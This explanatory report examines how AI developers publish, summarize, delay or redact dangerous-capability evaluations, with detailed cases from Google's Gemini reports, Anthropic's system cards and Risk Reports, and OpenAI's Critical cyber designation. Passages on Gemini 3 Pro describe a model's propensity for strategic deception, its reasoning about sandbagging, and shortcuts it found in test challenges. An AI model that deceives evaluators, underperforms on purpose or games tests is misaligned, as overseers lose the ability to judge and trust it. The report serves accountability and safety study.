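# Keeping dangerous-capability evaluations out of public model reports: practice, arguments and outside verification

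## What dangerous-capability evaluations are and where their results go

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test new models for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm. These tests mostly concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Developers publish some of the results in the model report that accompanies a new model, which Google calls a model card and Anthropic and OpenAI call a system card. They publish other results later or in a different document, summarize them in a sentence, or share them only with a government body. People disagree about how much should be public, partly because details that help outsiders judge a model might also help an attacker, and partly because outsiders can't easily check private results.

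*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) separates two things a developer should find out about a model: whether it is capable of causing extreme harm, and whether it has a propensity to do so. Dangerous-capability evaluations test only capability. The paper defines extreme harm as damage on the order of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable political disruption. It also proposes the blunt rule of treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for harm on that scale, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its makers' intentions. A high score on such an evaluation therefore shows how much now depends on the safeguards around the model, not that the released product will hurt anyone.

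### From threat model to decision

The steps in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) begin with the decision that the test is supposed to inform. The next step is a threat model, which describes who might do what with the system's help. The threat model determines which capability is critical, and the last step is to set a threshold above which that capability counts as dangerous. In the paper's running example, a decision maker has to choose whether to allow the deployment of an AI system, and worries that it could enable software developers with no security expertise to attack critical infrastructure.

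One of Anthropic's biology tests shows the chain in practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, defines a threshold called CB-2, which a model crosses if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. With such a model, a well-resourced team could do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a handful of world-leading specialists.

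Nobody can run that experiment for real, so for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave participants research tasks on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and graders assessed their reports. The model saved participants a lot of time, but the plans they produced with it were still not very feasible. According to results quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5, and 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without it. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic noted that the model overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work, and concluded that Mythos 5.2 does not cross CB-2.

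No formula converts 3 out of 10 into that verdict. thezvi agrees with the verdict, but he asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and he calls such marginal judgments a function of "vibes". The threshold's definition can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among recent changes to company policy, so the July wording may not be exactly what Anthropic applied to Mythos 5.2.

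Another weakness of the quoted results is that they rely on graders' and participants' estimates to compare using the model with working unaided. A control group would provide better evidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry account of current methods, describes trials in which novices attempt a simulated sequence of steps with and without the model, and testers compare how often they succeed. These trials are expensive, but developers can often avoid them. If a new model scores below one already judged safe on ordinary benchmarks, that comparison may be enough. Otherwise, testers look for a bottleneck, a skill that attackers typically lack, such as carrying out laboratory protocols, and check whether the model supplies it.

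Developers usually choose safeguards based on the verdict. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treats the model as having crossed the CB-1 threshold but not the higher CB-2. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. Anthropic released the model with expanded biological safeguards. Protections for CB-1 models generally include real-time classifiers, a bounty programme and security against weight theft. OpenAI grades its models on its own scale. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry, and applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

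An evaluation can change how a model is released even if it doesn't establish that the model has crossed a danger threshold. In 2025 Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-3 because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help with biological weapons, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). This caution can also lead to less disclosure. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic explains that once the necessary safeguards are in place, it matters less exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the company may discuss the question in less detail.

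### What a score depends on

A test score depends on both the model and the testers' efforts to draw out its abilities. These efforts, called elicitation, include better prompts, software tools, extra computation, and further training on the kind of task being tested. Testers who elicit poorly will record a low score for a capable model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching the effort a realistic adversary could manage and adding a margin, because people outside the company keep finding better techniques, often soon after release. As a result, a score that was accurate at launch can be too low a few months later.

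Refusals also distort scores. A finished model declines many dangerous requests, so it can fail a test of weapons knowledge that it would pass if it cooperated. Developers therefore keep a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals, to measure what someone could get out of the model if the safeguards failed. Anthropic tested both versions of Opus 5 on covert influence campaigns. The finished model refused the tasks, and the helpful-only version fell well short of running an operation on its own. If Anthropic had reported only the refusals, readers would not know whether the model could have done the tasks.

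In a long document, readers can easily miss which version of a model produced a result. The Opus 5 card runs to more than 190 pages, and its results come from the finished model with safeguards on unless Anthropic notes otherwise, so readers have to check which version each test used. A developer can also publish a score but leave out important details about it, such as which version it tested or what tools the model had.

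### The promises to publish

Much of the expectation that these results will be public comes from two sets of voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first in July 2023 (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). Eight more companies followed in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

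In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023), the companies commit to publishing a report for every significant new public model more powerful than the frontier at the time. The reports are to include the safety evaluations the companies conducted, but those for dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". The preamble omits this limit and describes the companies' duty as testing their systems and "making the results of those assessments public", so read alone it overstates what they promised.

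The second set is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies agreed to at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives the text, which commits the companies to public transparency about how they assess risks and set thresholds, "except insofar as doing so would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit to society. They "should still" share more detailed information that they cannot publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

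The Seoul text is looser than the White House one in letting companies withhold information on grounds of commercial secrecy, which the 2023 promise about reports did not, but tighter in providing for the withheld material to be shared with trusted actors. What "transparency on the implementation" requires is open to argument. A company could describe its process at length without publishing a single score, although the signatories separately reaffirmed the practice of reporting capabilities publicly. Neither text names anyone but the developer to decide when an exception applies, and neither sets a deadline for a model's report. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, addresses the open question of what should be public and what should go only to trusted actors in the period before training begins. California and the European Union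 have since passed laws that add duties to these promises.

### Five practices

Complaints about missing results tend to run together five practices that cost the reader quite different things.

The mildest way to keep dangerous-capability evaluations out of a model report is to publish them separately. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google issued a 14-page model card for the model and a separate 217-page safety and security report. Readers who open only the card get the short version, and those who want the evidence have to match claims across the two documents, but little else need be lost. thezvi praised the arrangement but criticized the long report for often giving scores without any way to tell what they meant.

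*Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) points out that OpenAI released its Deep Research model weeks before publishing the model's system card. Even if a late system card is complete, people have already been using the model by the time it appears, and any weaknesses critics find in the testing come to light after the release decision.

A reader who gets only a summary has to trust its conclusion. In its system card for *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, a version of GPT-5.5 for the life sciences, OpenAI describes the model's abilities outside biology as comparable to those of GPT-5.5 and therefore gives no evaluation results for them. The comparison may well be right, and readers can look up GPT-5.5's results, but they can't check from the card whether the two models are comparable.

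Redaction removes passages from a document that the developer otherwise publishes. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has a section headed "Redaction scope and transparency". Transparency about the cuts matters as much as their scope. If a black bar or a note marks a cut, readers know that something is missing and roughly where. Without a mark, the remaining text looks complete, and readers may draw a confident conclusion from an incomplete argument.

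Finally, a developer can give results only to reviewers or governments, an arrangement the Seoul commitments provide for. The public may then not even know that a result exists. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the UK's AI Safety Institute for evaluation, but when Nolan and Kahn asked in April 2025 whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone to the British or American government testers, the company did not answer. The public therefore could not tell whether those testers had examined the model.

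Developers combine these practices in different ways, and how much a reader loses depends on the combination. A short summary does little harm if the developer publishes the full report the same day. If the developer promises a full report but gives no date, then until it appears, readers are no better off than if the developer had withheld the results.

### Why "audit" is the wrong word

In April 2025, Gülen (2025) wrote in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google reserves some of its safety findings for a "separate audit". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which Fortune reported came out three weeks after the public preview, does not mention an audit. In it, Google promises to publish additional "reports focused on dangerous capability evaluations" at regular intervals.

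Shevlane and colleagues distinguish a developer's own evaluations from an external model audit, in which an independent auditor evaluates the model to judge, or help judge, whether it is safe to deploy. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) go further and call for third parties with deep access to non-public information to verify the developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its practices against relevant standards. They contrast this with companies "checking their own homework". They observe that public information rarely lets an outsider see whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. A second report from the same company is open to the same doubt.

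Large developers do build some independence into their own testing. Google's card lists "assurance evaluations" by staff outside the model development team, and a council within Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, reviewed data from them and made the release decisions. Shevlane and colleagues recommend this kind of separation but classify it as internal evaluation, since everyone involved works for the developer. Outside testers also contribute to some model reports. The British testing body, now called the AI Security Institute, ran cyber tests on Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic included them in a card whose evaluations it mostly ran in-house. Such tests provide independent evidence about one set of abilities but don't amount to an audit of the rest of the card.

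Google had promised more of its own reporting, but a reader who took the word "audit" at face value in April 2025 would have thought that an outside body had examined Google's unpublished findings or was about to.

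## Google's separate reports on Gemini models

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that Google called the release a preview, but people could use the model through the company's AI Studio and Google Labs products, and Google said it was making it widely available to American college students. A short card followed on 16 April. Over the next year and a half, Google first promised to publish dangerous-capability results in separate reports, then put them in the model card, and later moved them to a separate document.

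### Two versions of one card

In the April card, Google listed evaluations under its Frontier Safety Framework among the tests it had run before release. The framework is Google DeepMind's policy defining its capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), and describing how it tests for them. The card contained no results from those evaluations. Its safety figures measured compliance with everyday content rules, for example how often the model produced forbidden text compared with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. On weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, Google only promised separate reports, with one "coming soon".

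By 9 May, Google had replaced that promise of dangerous-capability reports in the card's opening with a note that model cards may change from time to time, though it still said there that it would publish a technical report once per model family. The card now had a section for the dangerous-capability results, so the report that was coming soon had apparently become part of the card. This helped readers of the card, but it left them without a commitment to regular reports on later models. Google didn't flag that change, although it footnoted smaller ones such as the new order of rows in a table. Since Google revises a card under the same title, only someone with both versions can see what it removed.

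The new section was fairly specific. On Google's broad cybersecurity benchmark, the version released in March solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. On a second suite, which tests autonomous attacks, it solved 1 of 13 hard challenges. It averaged 0.73 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. It passed 2 of 5 tests of stealth and 2 of 11 tests of situational awareness, the ability to work out and use facts about its own setting. Google gave its finding on biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in words, saying that the model supplied detailed technical knowledge but did not consistently or completely get a user through the key bottleneck stages.

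Google concluded that the model had reached no CCL. The cyber results reached an alert threshold, which Google sets well below the CCL to give early warning, and the company said it would test more often and speed up its safeguards. The report covered chemistry poorly. Google ran no open-ended expert assessment of chemical risks itself. It said its outside testers covered chemistry, but in the section on these weapons it reported only its internal evaluations.

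Some of the everyday safety figures for the same model also changed between the two versions. In April Google reported 3.6% fewer text violations than for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and in May it reported 7.0% fewer. The reported improvement for images fell from 4.2% to 0.8%. Google said it had improved its automated tests and that readers shouldn't compare the new figures directly with those in earlier cards.

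### When did Google run the tests?

Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the April card "meager". He thought the missing results suggested that Google hadn't finished its safety testing before the release, and perhaps still hadn't. He said Google might instead have adopted a new policy of holding results back until it had released a model to all its users. Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

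The April card supports Google only on timing, since it lists the framework evaluations among tests held "prior to release". The May card is less clear. Google dropped that phrase from the equivalent sentence and said that its evaluations of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL.

That explanation relies on Google's alert thresholds, each set low enough that if a model stays below it, the company can assume no model developed before the next round of testing will reach the CCL. On this reasoning, good results for Gemini 2.0 could justify releasing 2.5 before anyone had finished testing it. The assumption held, since 2.5 reached an alert threshold but no CCL. But people had been using the model for at least three weeks, and possibly six, before readers of the card could learn about the alert. Google gave no test dates with this explanation,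 so it didn't answer Bankston's suspicion.

Bankston also worried that Google's plan to publish a fuller safety report only once per model family might leave out versions fine-tuned for uses such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. When Google updated 2.5 Pro in May, it repeated only some of the cyber tests and entered "N/A" for the new version in every other area, on the grounds that the earlier results covered it.

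A later model in the family shows the worry was reasonable. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google could not at first rule out that it had reached the CCL. Google did give this model its own card, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August. The family's technical report came out in late June, too early to settle the question for Deep Think.

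### The letter from British lawmakers

The dispute continued after the June report. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They objected to the delay in March and April, to a model card with no substantive detail about external evaluations, and to Google's refusal to confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in testing.

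The complaint about delay is open to challenge, since the Seoul commitments set no deadline. The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety evaluations on a set timeline, and to name the government agencies and other outside bodies that tested each model, with exact dates.

Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments, and that the AI Security Institute and other third parties check its models, with Gemini 2.5 "no exception". By Google's account, then, the institute had tested the model, but the statement Google sent to Nolan included no date and no findings. The institute's findings could have influenced the release only if it received the model before March.

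### The Gemini 3 Pro report

In November 2025 Google resumed publishing a separate document with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which is 25 pages long and covers five areas. Google found that the model had not reached a critical capability level (CCL) in any of them and approved it for release through its internal processes.

| Area | Main result | Version tested |
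|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accurate and occasionally actionable information, but generally too little novelty or detail to help low- and medium-resourced attackers significantly | Mostly an earlier version |
| Cybersecurity | 11 of 12 older hard challenges solved; 0 of 13 newer ones solved end to end; alert threshold reached | Final version for the older set |
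| Harmful manipulation | More persuasive than flashcards on most measures; no significant gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro | Several, including the final version |
| Machine-learning research | Better than Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks; overall score well below the alert threshold | Several, including the final version |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | 3 of 11 situational-awareness and 1 of 4 stealth challenges solved | An earlier version |

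The cyber section gives readers the most information. In the older challenges, the model has to carry out a single difficult step of an attack, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that succeeds in only 3% of its attempts has about a 90% chance of getting credit, since 1 − 0.97⁷⁵ ≈ 0.90. The score of 11 out of 12 therefore shows what the model can do at least occasionally, which is sensible to measure because an attacker can try again.

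Google also disclosed that the model had found an unintended shortcut on two of the eleven challenges it solved. Its experts read the transcripts, decided that the model could probably have solved both as intended, and kept them in the total. Without those two, the score would be 9 out of 12 instead of 11.

The older set had few unsolved tests left, so Google needed harder ones to tell whether the model had reached the CCL. It had already built 13 with an outside partner. Each simulates a whole attack, in which the model might have to scout a target, exploit a weakness, map the network and exploit a second weakness. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google said these preliminary results confirmed that the model was below the CCL.

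So the cyber verdict depends on the test that Google described least. A model that got through three of four stages in every simulated attack would also score 0 out of 13, and Google gave no figures for partial progress. It also didn't make clear whether the 75 attempts applied to the newer set. It is also hard to get from the score to the verdict, because the CCL concerns how much the model helps people carry out high-impact attacks, while the 13 challenges measure whether it can finish an attack alone. A human attacker could do the one stage that the model can't. Google's experts may have taken this into account when they reviewed the results, but Google didn't include their reasoning in the report.

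Comparisons with earlier models are also difficult. Google reported a score of 6 out of 12 on the hard challenges for the Gemini 2.5 models, up from the 4 out of 12 it had reported for 2.5 Pro in May, and did not explain the difference in the text. The higher score could come from a different Gemini 2.5 model or from extra attempts. Google warned that Gemini 3 Pro had better tools, longer runs and more attempts than earlier generations. But the appendix lists 100 attempts for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 75 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the claim about more attempts is true only for some of the older models.

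### Findings in words

For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, much of the evidence consists of experts' conclusions. Google's specialists compared the model's help with what an attacker could find on the internet and found minimal benefit, mainly saved time. Outside testers working on chemistry and biology found that the model could save time for trained users but gave less-trained people little help or even hindered them. For radiological and nuclear risks, outside testers judged the potential for misuse "moderate", the second of four grades, but the report doesn't include the criteria that separated a moderate answer from a significant one.

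The study with the strongest design in this part of the report is a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories. It compared the physical laboratory work of novices who had AI models with that of novices who had only the internet. The trial included Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models, but not Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind called the preliminary results a useful signal but reported no numbers from them.

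Google had also redefined the CCL since Deep Think reached the alert threshold. In May 2025, the CCL meant helping a low-resourced actor significantly, in a way that substantially increased their ability to cause a mass-casualty event. By November, it meant helping low- and medium-resourced actors, in a set of reference scenarios, in a way that would cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google considers the new definition better calibrated to real-world harm. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold under this definition.

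Yet Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Deep Think on a test about molecular cloning. Google may well be right that the old alert was too sensitive, but it did not report whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached that alert. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the reassuring result comes from the model and how much from the new definition of the alert.

### What readers could and couldn't check

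Readers of the November report can check much of the method. Google published the definition of each CCL, its scoring rules and the size of its manipulation study. In that study, 610 people recruited online either talked to a chatbot or read flashcards, and researchers then measured changes in their beliefs and their willingness to donate or sign a petition. Several of the benchmarks come from outside groups, which could in principle rerun them on the released model. Google also explained that it left out two of RE-Bench's seven tasks because they needed internet access, and that it gave the model 16 attempts at each of the other five, with up to two hours per attempt.

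Google quoted passages from the model's reasoning in a section on sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs badly to avoid looking dangerous. In one, the model considers whether it should "sandbag" and decides against it. Google said it had found no examples of sandbagging. Readers can partly judge for themselves from the quotations, though Google chose which ones to print.

The outside testers are much harder to assess. Apart from Panoplia, the report calls them only "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't tell even how many there were. Three months earlier, the British lawmakers had asked Google to name such bodies. Without names, readers can't look into a tester's experience or funding, or ask the tester whether Google summarized its findings fairly. Google repeatedly described the outside results as consistent with its own, but for most of them it gave no figures that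 would allow a comparison.

The report included some unwelcome findings, such as outside testers' finding that the model had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts answered that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was too weak at stealth and situational awareness. That answer depends on the 15 challenges in the table's last row, which Google ran on an earlier version of the model. The May card and the report's introduction to the subject both list 16 such challenges. The missing one is a stealth test, and the report doesn't explain its absence.

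Google also used the earlier version for all the external testing and the full set of weapons evaluations. According to Google DeepMind, the final model showed no material change in capability, and limited extra weapons tests gave no reason to repeat the full set. Testing an earlier version is a practical way to finish before a launch, and small late changes to a model may make little difference. But Google didn't describe the changes or say how large a difference it would have considered material, so readers have to trust that the two versions were close enough.

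### The releases of 2026

By late July 2026, Google DeepMind's website described the November arrangement as the company's general practice, with full results and mitigation plans in its safety reports and summaries in the model cards. Google DeepMind added that the framework involves outside parties "where required or appropriate". Neither statement commits Google to a publication date or a minimum level of detail.

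The only model listed under that description was still Gemini 3 Pro, although Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, according to The Blaze's *Normal people want AI that lies less and protects more* (2026). Google may still have published something about the newer model's dangerous capabilities, such as a summary in its model card, or it may have had no new assessment to report. In November, Google had said that it reassesses later versions of a model only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Google decides whether a new version meets that test.

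Google DeepMind had meanwhile revised the policy behind these reports, its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The April 2026 version includes Tracked Capability Levels, which prompt assessment and safeguards when a risk becomes significant but before a model reaches a CCL (frontierrisk, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). Reports can therefore now cover risks below the CCLs.

Gemini 4 Argon did get a separate report. Google announced the model on 30 September, giving access first to selected cyber defenders and early testers. It opened the model to developers, businesses and subscribers on 13 October, according to Gulf News' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon AI model for developers, businesses* (2026). Google also published a safety post that day, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, by Dragan and Popa (2026). The separate report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety &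 Security Report* (2026), is dated only "October 2026" on its cover. If it appeared with the safety post, readers had it on the day of general release, which would count as deployment under the lawmakers' definition, but the first users would already have had the model for about two weeks.

During that limited release, Google also said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*. The process let officials see the model early but did not commit Google to publishing their findings.

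The Argon report is more than eight times as long as the Gemini 3 Pro report. Its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons alone takes up about 12 pages, roughly half the length of the entire Gemini 3 Pro report. Google gave external testing its own heading in each of the three misuse areas: those weapons, cyberattack and manipulation. It also added an assessment of how far AI has automated research inside Google DeepMind, and concluded that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration, though some parts of the work were becoming automated. Another new section assesses the risk of losing control of the model and lists the key assumptions behind that assessment, so critics can dispute them specifically.

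The findings were also more serious. In passages quoted by thezvi, Google said it could not rule out that Argon without safeguards was approaching the CCLs for cyberattack and biological risks, as well as the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. It had added new safeguards in response. Google said the report was longer because advancing capabilities require "greater transparency and accountability to the public".

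Although the report was long, thezvi found its table of thresholds confusing and thought Google kept its description of the safeguards vague to protect trade secrets. He also objected that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.1 Pro on some measures and Gemini 3.8 Flash on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. He wrote that the clearest case was sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

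## How other developers divide public and restricted results

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI put dangerous-capability results in a model's main safety document, while Google now summarizes them in the model card and gives the full results separately. Anthropic also publishes regular reports that each cover all its models, and it has written rules on what it may cut from them.

### Anthropic's system cards

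Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model. The card for Claude Opus 5.5 covers biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research and cyberattack, and includes some of the reasoning behind Anthropic's verdicts. In biology, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, the threshold for help with novel weapons. In AI research, Anthropic judged the model far from able to replace the company's scientists and engineers, and saw no sustained doubling of its own pace of development because of AI.

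The Opus 5.5 card relies on another document for its full argument about alignment risk, which here means the risk that a model causes catastrophic harm through its own misbehaviour. Anthropic judges that this risk remains low overall, "as set out in our August 2026 Risk Report". According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that report describes the company's position on 15 July, almost ten weeks before the card's date of 22 September. The card does include newer tests of how the model behaves.

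Anthropic mentions outside testers briefly. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, it names METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and describes METR's findings as consistent with its own. Three weeks later, in the summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic again said external testing was consistent with its own findings but didn't name the tester.

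Anthropic also logs corrections to its cards, so readers can see what changed and when. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had rated alignment risk "low" although the body of the card rated it "very low". Google gave no such notice when it edited the Gemini 2.5 card to remove its promise of separate reports.

### From a safeguards report to Risk Reports

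In May 2025, Anthropic placed a model, Claude Opus 4, under its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It published the model's evaluation results in the system card and described the safeguards against misuse in a separate report.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) published the external version of a separate "sabotage risk report" on Claude Opus 4.6. The company explained that it was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research, and that the assessments needed for this were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced its whole safety policy with version 3.0, which introduced Risk Reports.

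These reports now cover much of what both earlier documents covered. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the threats Anthropic has considered, the evaluation results for each model, the safeguards and how well they work, and the risk that remains after them. It also includes updates on the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic then has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

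Each Risk Report covers every model publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. A model released just after that date could therefore go about seven months without appearing in one, because the current report may take up to a month to come out and the next up to six months more. Until then, readers have to rely on the model's system card.

Risk Reports can also cover models that never get a system card because Anthropic never releases them. Two appear in the August report. Anthropic has no plan to release the stronger one, which it calls Model 2 (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to thezvi. On a general capability index it was only 1.5 points ahead, which he equates to about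 a month of progress. He suspects that the index understates Model 2's capability because Anthropic built the model for internal work. If Anthropic had published results only at release, outsiders would have learned nothing about Model 2.

The main threats in Anthropic's risk reports are misalignment, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. Cyber risk isn't on the list, which thezvi finds odd. Anthropic does publish cyber scores, and the Mythos 5.1 card includes results on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and two other evaluations. But its coverage of the core threats includes no overall risk argument about hacking like the one it makes about weapons.

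Anthropic has also changed what counts as a reassuring result in biology. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the novel-weapons threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may significantly help relevant actors but concluded that they do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the same evidence could have supported the opposite conclusion. thezvi considers substitution for experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path. Anthropic did publish the finding next to the new definition, so readers can compare the two.

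### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule and promises extra analysis when an important model arrives between them. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company broke this promise with Claude Mythos Preview, which was significantly more capable than any model in the February Risk Report. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, but the post cites two signs that outside companies had been using it well before then. Anthropic's risk update mentioned earlier limited access for a small set of customers, and the announcement included testimonials from launch partners.

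Anthropic revised its rules for these extra analyses on 26 May. In the July version, one trigger is the public deployment of a significantly more capable model. Another is a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research, after which Anthropic has 30 days to publish. A model offered only to selected partners does not clearly meet either condition. If its main new danger were help with biological weapons, Anthropic could argue that it did not have to publish an analysis until general release, even though people outside the company were already using the model.

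The distinction matters because Anthropic still releases its Mythos models to selected customers. When it launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, it limited Mythos, which has fewer safeguards for cybersecurity and life sciences, to organizations in a verification programme, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

### What Anthropic redacts, and who sees it

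Anthropic's policy lists four reasons for cutting text from a public Risk Report: legal obligations, including national security restrictions and contracts; intellectual property; public safety, where the information could help someone cause harm; and personal privacy. The reasons are "not limited to" these four. The company promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to justify it briefly, but warns that the justification will often be very general.

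Two of those reasons dominate in practice, at least in the Mythos Preview risk update, where Anthropic said it had removed text that would increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. The two deserve different treatment from readers because a missing laboratory detail may have little bearing on whether the conclusion is right. A trade secret about how Anthropic trained the model could matter a good deal, for example if the training had taught the model to hide its reasoning.

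Readers learn more from some marked redactions than from others. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic listed one appendix in the table of contents only as "[Appendix redacted]", without its title, between a summary of its protection levels and a section on the security of its model weights. The Next Web reports that Anthropic redacted an incident from the August report, and counts disclosing it among the things that would settle doubts about the report. Anthropic had Claude assess the redacted passage, but a review by the company's own model is unlikely to do much to reassure readers who doubt the company's account.

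At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the final report without redactions, and all staff with ordinary clearance receive a minimally redacted version. Some outside reviewers also see non-public material, as METR did for one section of the February report, described in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic would find it risky to publish a conclusion that the redacted text contradicts, because any of those employees could object. But they work for the company, and most outsiders will never hear their objections.

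The rule about marking cuts applies to Risk Reports but not to system cards, where Anthropic can shorten or omit its account of a test without leaving a black bar. Even in a Risk Report, readers can see where text was removed but can't tell whether a topic was left out from the start. thezvi was moderately reassured by the August report and impressed by how much Anthropic had chosen to reveal, provided the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research organization GovAI, also welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

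### OpenAI's Critical designation

OpenAI announced its concern about GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities before it released the model or the main evidence. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, using internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments.

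In a later post on its preparations for the release, OpenAI set out what Critical means under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses for severe risks. A model qualifies if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for a complete cyberattack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

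OpenAI promised more detail in the system card at launch. That detail came on 3 September, nearly four weeks after the first warning, when the company confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find new vulnerabilities in many "well-protected systems" and work out how to attack them, without a human directing each stage. This is close to the first condition in the definition of Critical but looser, because the definition requires critical systems and flaws of all severity levels.

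Some of Astra's scores are also public. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that Astra reached 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, well ahead of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic uses both benchmarks too, so outsiders can attempt a rough comparison between the companies if they check that the models had similar tools and numbers of attempts.

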